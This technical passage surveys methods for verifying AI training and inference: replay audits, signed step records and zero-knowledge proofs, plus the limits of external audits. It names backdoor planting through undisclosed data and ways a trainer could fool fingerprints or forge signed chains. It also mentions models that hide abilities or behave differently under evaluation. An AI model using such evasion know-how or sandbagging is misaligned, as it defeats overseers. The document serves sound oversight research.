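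The procedure guarantees the right result only if at least one company is honest. If all of them return the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee never starts. If they return different false results, the referee still accepts one of them. The customer also has to pay for the job at least twice. Verde depends on reproducible operations, but the version of RepOps that Arun and colleagues tested worked only on single GPUs. Open-1B addresses this important limitation by ordering the sums between GPUs.

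### Ruling out undisclosed data

Gensyn claims that audits of Open-1B can expose a developer who uses undisclosed data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. The reasoning is sound for a single step. If an auditor starts from the published state, uses the published text and gets the published hash, they have shown that the step needed no other data. An exact match also rules out the trick that Thudi and colleagues described, in which different data leads to almost the same weights.

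Verifying the finished model requires every training step to match, as well as the starting weights, which an auditor can regenerate from the seed. Gensyn cites research showing that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, and those could all fit into one step. If auditors check a share c of the steps, their chance of catching a single false step is c. A random sample of 3,200 steps would almost certainly expose a developer that falsified 0.1 percent of all steps, but it would catch a single false step only about 4 percent of the time.

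No single auditor is likely to check the whole run, which would occupy one H100 for about 880 days. Gensyn therefore proposes that many people each check a small part. How they divide the work matters a great deal. If each auditor picks one of S steps at random, the chance that a given step is still unchecked after n audits is

(1 − 1/S)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/S).

If auditors chose steps at random, about 37 percent of the steps would still be unchecked after 80,957 audits, the same number as there are steps in the run. Reaching every step would take about 960,000 random audits on average. If each auditor were instead assigned a stretch of 100 steps, about 810 auditors with one H100 each could cover the run in a little over two days. Most would finish in about 25 hours, and those assigned the larger steps at the end would need about 50.

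The auditors must also be honest. An auditor who colludes with the developer can report a match without replaying the step. If a tenth of the auditors did this, and three randomly chosen auditors reported on each step, about 81 steps would have only dishonest reports. A false report of a mismatch does less harm, because anyone can rerun the step to refute it.

In its report on the run, Gensyn does not state how many steps outsiders have replayed. Gensyn itself compared the hashes of steps that were repeated when the run stopped and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which happened several times. These comparisons tested whether the cluster could repeat its own work, which is easier than getting the same bits from a different make of processor.

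Even with full coverage, the published data could contain a backdoor. The training mix has about 332 million documents, far too many for people to read. Gensyn took them from existing public collections, so an auditor could check whether Gensyn added anything. But someone might have planted harmful text in the original collections. Gensyn acknowledges that an audit does not remove a model's biases. It only guarantees that anyone looking for the causes of those biases is searching the data the model was trained on.

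Readers also have to trust the RepOps library, which Gensyn calls proprietary, although the company has published the training code. If the library altered the weights at a certain step, the auditor's copy would alter them too, and the hashes would match. Using several types of computer would not expose this, because Gensyn supplies the library for all of them. An independent group could write its own version from a complete description of the arithmetic and test it against the published hashes. That description would have to be precise enough to settle details such as fused instructions, on which the existing accounts conflict.

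An auditor must also be able to get the original version of the library later. Gensyn warns that updates to its inference software have changed the output bits, so records from one version may fail a check with the next, and it advises users to check old records with the version that produced them. The same precaution would apply to Open-1B, because its hashes would be of little use if the original library were no longer available.

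Gensyn has a commercial interest in these results. Its public summary, *Verde*, presents the system as part of a planned market in which anyone can rent out computing power and customers can verify the work. Gensyn announced a public sale of its crypto token in December 2025. It also names the investment firm a16z crypto among its backers, and one of Verde's authors works at that firm's research arm. Gensyn's own staff measured the costs of Open-1B, and several of the figures are unflattering, but outsiders can test for themselves whether they can reproduce any step.

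## Checking a private training run

Anyone can replay Open-1B because Gensyn published its weights, data and code. A developer that keeps these secret can instead let a program on its own machines replay parts of the run and sign the results, open the records to one auditor, or prove cryptographically that it did the declared work.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that needs less computation and no secret hardware or proofs. A language model temporarily overfits to the text it has just trained on, so a verifier can test whether the model shows traces of the declared data in roughly the declared order. But those traces remain even if the developer also trains on undeclared text. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that these tests did not reliably detect added data, and designed a system that replays training steps instead.

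### A signed record of every step

In Liu and Sharma's system, called Witnesses, a program runs alongside the training software and writes a record of every step:

1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, and hashes of the data batch.
2. The trainer runs the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The program hashes these entries together with secret material and turns the hash into a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. In the experiments it selected 1 percent of steps.
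4. If it selects the step, it reruns the computation from the same inputs and compares the results with the record.
5. It signs the record and adds it to the chain.

Each record contains a hash of the previous record, so a trainer cannot remove or alter a record without breaking the chain. The program signs each record with a new key, which it derives by hashing the previous key. The first record fixes the starting weights, the training code and a one-time number that ties the chain to a single attempt.

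The replay happens during training, on the trainer's own GPUs, so the trainer does not have to store checkpoints for a later audit or show the verifier its training method. The verifier needs only the chain, the starting state and the final weights.

The data hashes let a verifier check whether the run used a particular passage, such as a question from a benchmark. The program hashes every sequence of a fixed number of consecutive tokens, and the verifier looks for the passage's hashes in the chain. A trainer could defeat this search by rewording the passage, because changing one token changes the hash of every sequence that contains it. The program also measures the size of the compiled training code, since a trainer could otherwise hide data in it.

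### Fingerprinting the weights

Hashing all the weights at every step is slow, as Open-1B showed. Witnesses instead multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, much narrower random matrix Q and hashes the product θQ, which contains only a few weighted sums for each row of weights.

Suppose a row has the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the program multiplies them by 1, 2 and 3 and records the sum, 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.5. Changing any single weight changes the sum, so to hide a change, the trainer has to alter at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for example by raising the first to 0.4 and lowering the second to 0.4. Liu and Sharma prove that with l random sums per row, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

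The chance of catching a false step depends on how the trainer cheats. If the trainer swaps the weights between two steps, the fingerprint at the end of one record won't match the one at the start of the next, and the verifier rejects the chain. If the trainer uses undeclared data within a step, only a replay can expose it. When the program replays 1 percent of steps, it has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one if 100 steps are false, and a 99 percent chance if about 460 are. In experiments with a model of 100 million parameters, Liu and Sharma detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. But they spread the altered text evenly over the run. A trainer that put all its undeclared text into one step would have only a 1 percent chance of being caught.

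The guarantee is much weaker for changes that the trainer designs to be invisible to the fingerprint. It can do this because the multipliers are visible in the chain. If it alters only the weights and leaves the optimizer state correct, a replay compares the two fingerprints, finds them equal, and then compares just one weight chosen at random. If m of the model's N weights are false, the chance of detection is

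0.01 · m/N.

For a hidden change to 21 of a model's 2 billion weights, that is about one in ten billion. The fingerprint's security against small, targeted changes therefore depends on whether such changes can do anything useful.

Liu and Sharma tested the fingerprint by trying to change a trained model's predictions on chosen texts while preserving its predictions on the training data. They removed the part of every update that the fingerprint could detect. The fingerprint still changed for every model they made this way. It would have stayed the same in exact arithmetic, so the change presumably came from rounding errors in the attack. An attacker who calculated in higher precision might leave smaller errors. When they instead altered selected parts of a model directly, the changes that escaped detection had almost no effect on its predictions.

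The largest performance test trained a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two H100 GPUs. Witnesses increased the time per step by a factor of at most 1.19 and memory use by a factor of at most 1.11. Most of the extra time went into writing the records and copying the optimizer state to ordinary memory in case the program had to replay the step. A verifier can check the chain on one CPU core as it arrives, without storing it. The overhead is far lower than Open-1B's, mainly because the replay does not have to produce the same bits on another kind of processor.

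### Rounding and the signing program

Replaying each step on the same GPUs with the same compiled code avoids most of the mismatches that affect other methods. Each step still has to be deterministic, so a trainer whose kernels use atomic additions must replace them first. Liu and Sharma found that a short run produced identical losses with and without Witnesses.

One shortcut could reintroduce rounding errors. To save memory, the program recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones instead of keeping a copy. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 gives 1000, and subtracting 4 then gives 996 instead of the original 1000. A replay that starts from 996 may not match the original run, and the description of the system does not explain how the system prevents this.

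The final check, in which the verifier applies the fingerprint to the finished weights and looks for the resulting hash in the chain, has a related problem. Even a tiny difference in the sums would change the hash, and the verifier's computer may produce one by adding the numbers in a different order. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes exact arithmetic, while their experiments allow a relative difference of 10⁻⁵ between fingerprints. Such a tolerance works on the weighted sums but not on their hashes. A practical version would have to publish the sums or require everyone to add the numbers in the same order.

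The system's main weakness is that the trainer controls the machine that produces the evidence. The signing keys are inside an obfuscated program, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. A trainer that extracted the keys could sign any chain. It could also work out which steps the program would replay and cheat only on the others. The program shares a Python session with the trainer's code, which gives the trainer another way to interfere with it. Liu and Sharma call their protection against this "best-effort".

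Liu and Sharma tested the program by giving it to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and telling it to forge a chain. The agent failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the program would withstand a company with months to work on it and billions of dollars at stake, and they do not claim that it is fully secure. They suggest replacing it with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that it ran a program correctly, but their performance figures are for the obfuscated version.

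The proof also assumes that a trainer gets only one attempt per one-time number and that an aborted run counts as a failure. Otherwise a trainer could abandon a run whenever the program selected a false step. Large runs often stop for innocent reasons, as Open-1B's did several times, so a verifier would need a rule for restarts that a cheating trainer could not exploit.

### ReplayAudit

An auditor that is allowed to see the training state doesn't need a trusted program on the trainer's machine. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents such an audit for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them.

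At each step, the provider commits to the batch, the training state, and the loss and weight-update size it reports. It also saves regular checkpoints. When the run ends, it seals all the records with a final commitment. The auditor selects steps at random only after this commitment. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and replays the training from there. The auditor accepts only bit-exact matches.

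In the main test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor selected ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the provider had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there, so it never reached the skipped update. Xia and colleagues then checked steps 19 and 51 separately, and the replay exposed both faults. A run without planted faults passed.

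Training took 363 seconds and the audit about 145, or 40 percent as long. The auditor replayed 34 steps, some of them more than once. Checking a single step can require replaying several others, because the auditor has to start from a checkpoint and also verify the loss of the preceding step. In a long run with the same number of selected steps, the audit would take a much smaller share of the training time, but it would also cover a smaller part of the run.

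Xia and colleagues tried to find false steps with fewer replays by sampling mostly suspicious steps. They ranked the steps by how unusual the reported figures were and took 80 percent of the sample from the most unusual 15 percent. In 7B runs of 200 steps, this group contained 9 of 15 steps with a learning rate four times too high, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. They then timed audits of a 1.5B model with and without the ranking, using sample sizes chosen to give each method a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step. The ranking cut the audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with false learning rates, but increased it by 38 percent for skipped updates.

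A real auditor could not choose its sample size this way, because Xia and colleagues chose theirs knowing which steps were false. The provider also writes the figures that determine the ranking, so it could make a false step look ordinary. Proof-of-Learning's rule of checking the largest updates has the same weakness, although ReplayAudit normally draws a fifth of its sample from all the remaining steps.

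Deterministic kernels account for nearly all the provider's extra training time. On the 7B model, they made training take 13 percent longer with 512-token sequences and 50 percent longer with 2,048-token sequences. Hashing the state and writing the commitments added less than 1 percent. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals bit for bit. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and software as the provider.

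### Why a proof needs exact arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover can keep its weights and data secret even from the auditor. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the usual form for inference. The prover publishes commitments to the weights θ and the input x, along with the output y and a proof. The proof shows that the prover knows values that match both commitments and satisfy

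y = f_θ(x),

where f is the model's computation. The verifier can check this without the weights. Many systems still reveal the model's architecture, and hiding that as well usually makes the proof more expensive.

The prover builds the proof by translating f into a very large set of equations between integers. This requires a definition of f that gives exactly one output for each input. Ordinary GPU inference lacks one because its output also depends on the kernels and the batch size. Even with a fixed order of addition, the equations would have to describe how each floating-point operation aligns exponents and rounds.

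Most systems therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of one small unit. With a unit of 0.01, the numbers 1.01 and 1.02 become 101 and 102. Their product is 10,302 ten-thousandths, which the program converts back to hundredths by dividing by 100 and dropping the remainder. The prover shows that it did this correctly with the equation

101 × 102 = 103 × 100 + 2

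and a check that the remainder, 2, is between 0 and 99. The result is 103, or 1.03.

The equations hold only modulo a prime number p, so numbers that differ by a multiple of p count as equal. If p were 10,007, then 10,302 would count as equal to 295, and a dishonest prover could claim that

101 × 102 = 2 × 100 + 95,

which would make the product 0.02. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, prevents this by proving limits on every quantity, so that no number in the equations can exceed p. Larger primes make such errors less likely but slow down the arithmetic.

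### How fast provers are now

zkLLM was the usual benchmark until recently. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Solberg's Sable runs on one GPU and proves a complete reply, including the random sampling of tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which also hides the weights.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights |
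|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to verify on one CPU core.

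Sable's proofs expose some values from inside the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Until someone adds a layer that hides these values, Sable is suitable only for open models. FlashProve measured its speed on texts of only 1,024 tokens. According to Solberg, it proves only one token by default, the most probable one after the given text. An option covers every token of a reply with a looser test. However, FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as complete.

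Both systems also replace the original model with an integer version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the BF16 model rank the same token first at 86.3 percent of positions. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. As with Karim's tritify, a company has to serve the integer version from the start. Song's proof accepts ordinary floating-point results, but only by allowing a margin that a dishonest provider can exploit.

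Proofs of training are at a much earlier stage. A training run consists of many steps that depend on one another, and the prover has to cover the gradients and the optimizer as well as the forward pass. Allen and colleagues credit a system called Kaizen with a better way of combining the proofs of many steps. Speeds are available for several other systems:

- zkDL takes less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters, according to Liu and Sharma, who still consider such methods too slow for large runs.
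- VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one LoRA step on one small batch, for a model with 13 billion parameters.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates costs for larger language models by timing single operations on made-up data and adding up the results, so its figures do not come from a complete proof.

Nobody has yet proved the complete training of a large language model.

### Proving 16-bit GPU arithmetic directly

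*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove training without converting the model to fixed point. Its equations would split each BF16 number into its sign, exponent and mantissa, treat these as integers, and check the multiplication, addition and rounding. Each multiplication and addition would take about 90 equations. For functions of a single BF16 number, the prover could use a table of all 65,536 possible inputs.

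Checking every operation this way would take far too much computation, so the auditor checks only a sample. During training, the developer publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step. Devices on the network lines between servers independently hash the traffic, which makes it harder to fabricate a run. The auditor later picks a step and 4,605 random entries from one of that step's intermediate results. The developer reruns the step on its GPUs and proves that these entries are correct. The chance of missing every false entry is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1 percent of all entries in the result are false, but 63 percent if only 0.01 percent are.

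Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly for deterministic kernels. They cite an earlier estimate that proving training with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Their own estimate is based on a design rather than a working prover. They expect a first usable version to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems, including a proof of the backward pass for a network with at least a million parameters.

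As described, the equations also don't match the arithmetic of real GPUs. They add products one at a time and round each sum to the nearest value, but Khattak and Mikaitis found that tensor cores add products in blocks and cut off the surplus bits. An honest developer's results would therefore often fail the check. A working version would have to encode the rules for each generation of GPU. Those rules are now largely known, but each new chip would need its own equations and another round of tests.

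### Proofs compared with replay

Replaying an answer takes about as much computation as producing it, or less if the verifier can process the finished text in one pass. Proving it takes 41 to 95 times as much. Proving every answer would be a large burden for a company, but a verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample instead. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate per token, proving Cankaya's sample of 3,200 requests with 6,000 tokens each would cost about $300 for a model with 32 billion parameters. The need to serve an integer model is therefore probably a greater obstacle to inference audits than the price of the proofs.

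Training proofs take longer than replay. Xia and colleagues replayed a LoRA step of a 7B model in about 3.6 seconds, while VeriLoRA's proof takes 250 seconds for a model roughly twice as large. The GPUs and batch sizes differ, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude. Open-1B showed that replay also scales to full training runs, which no zero-knowledge system has come close to doing.

### What the verifier sees and whom it trusts

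A proof takes more computation than a replay because it keeps the weights and data secret, while a replay reveals them to the person or program that runs it. In ReplayAudit, the auditor runs the replay, so the provider has to trust the auditor with its secrets or agree on a secure facility for the replay. Witnesses uses a program on the trainer's machine instead, which keeps the data private but requires the verifier to trust the program.

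| Method | What the verifier sees | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Starting state, final weights and hashes of the data | The signing program on the trainer's machine |
| ReplayAudit | Weights, checkpoints and the batches it replays | Its own computers and the GPU software |
| FlashProve | Prompt, answer and a commitment to the weights | The cryptography and the proof software |
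| Proposed proof of BF16 training | Hashes, the number of layers and the approximate size of the model | The cryptography, the proof software and the devices on the network lines |

Witnesses would require a developer that keeps its weights private to show the final weights to the verifier. FlashProve avoids this, but its commitment identifies the weights only by a hash. Its proof shows that the committed weights produced the answer. The verifier still needs other evidence that these are the weights the developer tested for safety, or that they came from the declared training run.

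Hidden data raises a similar difficulty, because a proof that a run used the dataset behind a certain hash does not reveal what the dataset contains. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system that addresses this. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. An auditor can then choose a calculation to run on the data or the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The auditor does not need to see the data, but it has to know which calculation to request.

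## What a company audit could recompute

A developer can show an on-site auditor weights, data and logs that it would never publish. The auditor can then replay work on the same type of GPU with the original software, which avoids most rounding problems. We assume the developer cooperates but would gain from a favourable report, so the auditor can't simply trust its records. The table lists four claims such a developer might make.

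| Claim | What the developer records | What the auditor reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get the model that the company evaluated | Hash of the evaluated weights; production prompts, answers, seeds, batch sizes and choice of model | Random production requests, on the evaluated weights |
| An evaluation ran as described | Questions, test program, settings, grader and every transcript | The transcripts and the grading |
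| Training used the declared data | Starting weights, data order, code, software versions and checkpoints | Random segments of the run |
| Training used the declared amount of compute | The same, plus the times and GPUs of every job on the cluster | The same segments, with a count of their operations |

In each case the developer has to commit to the records before the auditor draws its sample.

### The served model

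To link an evaluation to the product, the auditor loads the weights identified by one hash and reruns both evaluation transcripts and production requests. If the outputs match the records in both cases, the model in the company's safety report also generated the sampled answers. The check takes little computing power. Cankaya's sample of 3,200 requests needs less than three GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, if the auditor can process each finished text in one pass.

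The developer's log may not show what customers received. Anthropic gives two examples: a routing service that substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who alters the tokens on their way to the user. Rerunning the log would detect neither. The auditor can send its own requests through the public service, without identifying itself, and check that the log contains the answers it received.

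A product may also use several models. *OPEN-1B* cites an Anthropic help page that explains why Claude switched models in a user's conversation. In such cases, the developer has to record which model handled each request, and the auditor has to check that the developer evaluated every model it used.

A match identifies the model but not the rest of the system, such as filters that block some requests. It also does not show that the model behaves the same way outside a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

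### A reported evaluation

Most evaluations are small enough to rerun in full. A thousand tasks of 10,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1.4 GPU-hours at the same speed. Even if generating the answers one token at a time took a hundred times as long, eight GPUs would finish in about 17 hours. The auditor also has to rerun the grading, so if another model did it, the developer must keep that model's weights and settings too.

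Matching transcripts do not show that the developer reported every attempt. If repeated runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will score about 3.7 points above the average, and every transcript from it will match on replay. To prevent selective reporting, the developer can commit to a test plan beforehand and log every use of the test program. The auditor can compare that log with the cluster's job records.

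A rerun also can't show whether the test was good. If a model has learned to hide a dangerous ability, the rerun will reproduce its evasive answers exactly.

### The training data

A replay of training requires far more records. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a trained model: the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software from the AI framework down to the compiler, and the hardware, including drivers and the connections between GPUs. The Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation standard, asks developers in its highest class to disclose 17 components, but Hatta points out that someone who rebuilds the model from them may still get different weights.

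Good records could make replay unnecessary if an outsider kept them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) is a platform that runs the training itself, hashes the datasets, settings, software environment and finished model, and signs the resulting record. Developers can upload only inputs and parameters, because anyone who could run their own code on the platform could falsify the record. So far it supports only simple classification and regression tasks, and everyone has to trust its operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform.

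Large developers write their own training code and run it on their own clusters, so they could sign false logs. A signature shows only that nobody changed the logs afterwards. An auditor can test whether the logs were true by replaying random segments of the training run.

The hardest claim to check is that the developer did not train on certain data, such as the questions in a test. A test with 500 questions of 200 tokens each has only 100,000 tokens, a small fraction of one training batch. The auditor can search the declared data for these questions, which takes much less computation than replaying the run. But if the developer trained on them in a single undeclared batch, the auditor would find out only by replaying the segment that contains that batch. If the developer started from an older model or used text that another model wrote, the auditor must also ask how that model was trained.

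### The amount of compute

Replaying a segment shows how many operations it needs, and adding up the segments gives the total for the declared run. This total is only a lower limit on the developer's computation because it excludes failed experiments and undeclared runs. A developer will usually be tempted to understate the figure because regulation can depend on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

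The hardware sets an upper limit on computation, which can be much higher than the amount a training run used. The throughput that Gensyn measured for Open-1B implies about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 4.5 × 10²¹ for the whole run. The 48 GPUs could in theory have performed about 26 times as many in the 27.8 days of training. Power readings would not have revealed the difference, because the GPUs drew about half of their maximum power on average while doing about 5 percent of their maximum arithmetic.

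To narrow the range, the auditor has to measure how fast the declared software runs and account for the cluster's remaining time. Open-1B occupied its cluster for 29.5 days, of which 1.7 days, or about 6 percent, went on failures and other engineering problems. In a run of 10²⁶ operations, 6 percent would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

### An illustration with 10²⁶ operations

The following example uses assumed numbers. A developer trains a model with a trillion parameters in 10²⁶ operations and divides the run into 10,000 segments of 10²² operations each. The auditor picks 300 of them at random. Replaying these takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the original compute. With 10,000 GPUs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, it takes

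3 × 10²⁴ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 750,000 seconds,

or about nine days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the replay would cost about $4 million.

An auditor might recompute 300 of 10,000 segments, chosen at random. If 1 percent of the segments are false, the auditor finds at least one false segment with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only one segment is false, the probability of finding it is 300/10,000 = 0.03.

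The developer also has to store the checkpoints. A checkpoint commonly takes 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight in BF16, four for a more precise copy and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. For a model with one trillion parameters, that is 14 terabytes per checkpoint, or 140 petabytes for 10,000 checkpoints. If the original run used 100,000 GPUs, it would last 29 days and produce a checkpoint about every four minutes, so the cluster would have to write 56 gigabytes per second.

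Longer segments save storage but make each replay more expensive. The table shows the effect when the auditor always replays 300 segments.

| Segments in the run | Storage for checkpoints | Compute to replay 300 | Time on 10,000 GPUs | Chance of finding a single false segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 PB | 30% | 87 days | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 140 PB | 3% | 9 days | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1,400 PB | 0.3% | 21 hours | 0.003 |

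Cutting the storage to a tenth multiplies the replay work by ten. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single false training step, the auditor would have to replay 95 percent of the run, however long the segments are.

Shorter segments make a larger fraud easier to detect. Suppose the developer falsifies one continuous stretch that makes up 1 percent of the run, and the auditor can replay 3 percent. With 10,000 segments, the auditor replays 300 and finds the fraud with probability 0.95. With 1,000 segments, it replays only 30, and the probability falls to 0.26.

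The developer could avoid most of the storage if the auditor drew its sample during training. After each segment, the developer would commit to the result, the auditor would decide at random whether to select that segment, and the developer would delete the checkpoints it no longer needed. The starting points of 300 segments take only 4.2 petabytes. But the auditor could not later examine the segments around a mismatch, so the developer might also keep a sparse set of checkpoints from the whole run.

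The nine-day estimate holds only if the replay runs as fast as the original. The auditor's 10,000 GPUs must also add up the gradients in the same order as the original 100,000 did. One machine could do this for Open-1B, but here a checkpoint alone would fill the memory of 175 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

Making the original run repeatable may well take more computing time than the audit. If the overhead were 10 percent, the upper end of the estimate by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it would take more than three times as much GPU time as replaying the 300 segments.

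### Hardware faults

A GPU sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. When this happens during training, the checkpoint contains the wrong result, so a replay on a healthy GPU does not match it even if the developer is honest.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of one training run on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Google wrote in its first report on its Gemini models (2023) that it expected such faults to affect training every week or two.

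Meta's figures amount to one fault per 144,000 GPU-days. The run in the illustration takes 2.9 million GPU-days, so it would have about 20 faults. If each left an error in a different segment, the auditor's sample would have about a 46 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor's own GPUs would have an expected 0.6 faults during the nine days. These numbers are rough, because Meta counted only faults that it noticed and that interrupted training. A developer would normally repeat the work affected by such faults, while errors from unnoticed faults stay in the model.

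One mismatch is therefore not proof of cheating. The auditor should first repeat the replay on other GPUs. If the second replay gives the same result as the first, the auditor and developer can search for the first operation where their outputs differ, as in Verde. A hardware fault should appear as a wrong output from one operation with correct inputs, whereas undeclared data would change the inputs from the start. A fault in one segment doesn't affect the checks of later segments, because each replay starts from the checkpoint the developer actually used.

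A dishonest developer could try to pass off a deliberate change as a fault. The auditor can make this harder by deciding in advance how many unexplained mismatches to allow. The developer can also look for faults during training, as Google did for Gemini by replaying computations to find the machines that had returned wrong results.

### Restarts, interventions and new software

At the rate Meta reported, the run in the illustration would have about 1,400 unexpected interruptions. Even with a checkpoint every four minutes, each would discard two minutes of work on average. The total loss would be about 7 percent of the run, or 7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a developer could falsely claim such losses to hide GPU time it had spent on something else. If the software is deterministic, the discarded steps should have the same hashes as the steps that replaced them. A developer that did lose the work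 can therefore support its explanation by logging a hash at every step, although a hash alone doesn't prove that the GPUs did the work twice.

After a failure, a developer may continue with fewer GPUs. *OPEN-1B* describes a small record that lets the run resume at exactly the same place in the data. It holds the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random number generator and the text left over from the last window. But the work may not divide evenly among the remaining GPUs. Each of Open-1B's main training steps had 288 small batches, six for each of the 48 GPUs. Losing one server of eight GPUs would leave 40, which could not share 288 batches equally. With 32 GPUs, each would get nine. The developer must also record each new arrangement of GPUs.

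People also sometimes intervene in training. When the loss of Google's PaLM model suddenly rose, its developers went back about 100 steps and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, according to their 2022 report. An auditor can't recompute such a decision and can only check that the logged change leads to the next checkpoint and that the developer logged the decision at the time.

Software changes during a run cause a similar problem. A new release can change the bits, so the developer has to save the complete software environment after every update. A random sample could miss a version used only briefly. If a version ran for ten of the 10,000 segments, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those ten only about 26 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore replay at least one segment from each version. The auditor also needs the original type of GPU, which may be hard to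 find a few years later.

### Reinforcement learning with tools

In reinforcement learning, a model may run programs, search the web or operate other software, and a grader then scores the result. The developer has to save every response from these tools, because a website may have changed by the time of the audit, and repeating a command could have real effects, such as sending an email twice. The auditor can then replay a session without contacting the tools:

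1. It loads the weights that generated the session and gives the model the same task.
2. It regenerates the model's tokens up to the first tool call and compares them with the log.
3. It inserts the recorded response and lets the model continue, repeating this for every call.
4. It grades the finished session again, if the grader is a program or a model that the developer has saved.
5. It computes the weight update from the graded sessions and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

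The developer must log more than the text. If the training program updates the weights during a session, the log must include which weights produced each token. Slow sessions may finish too late for their intended update, so the log must also list the sessions used in each update. The log takes little space, since a million sessions with 50 tool calls each and 8 kilobytes per response come to 400 gigabytes, about 3 percent of one checkpoint in the illustration.

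The auditor's main difficulty is knowing whether the saved responses are real. Suppose a model writes a program that fails its tests, but the developer records a pass in the log. The tokens, reward and weight update in the replay will all still match the log. A developer could falsify rewards in this way to train a behaviour it had not declared.

For self-contained tasks, the auditor can rerun the tests in a saved copy of the software environment, with the clock and random seeds fixed. Saved web pages can also replace a live search. If a task needs a live service, a device on the network could hash the responses as they arrive. This would show that the data came from outside the cluster, but not that an independent website had sent it, because the developer could be running that website. Human ratings have the same weakness, since the auditor can confirm how the developer used a rating but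 can't recompute the rater's judgment.

### What auditors may do at present

In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all safety-relevant information, names information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and says that outside evaluators see such material on the public's behalf. Сизов (2026) adds in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block their reports but can require them to remove some kinds of information, including details of its model architectures.

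These removals can be extensive. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such redactions would affect a recomputation result less, because an auditor could report that all 300 segments matched without revealing the architecture or the data. Readers would still have to trust the auditor to have drawn the sample and made the comparison properly.

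OpenAI announced a pilot with four assessors on November 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, who examine whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and also plans to test its monitoring.
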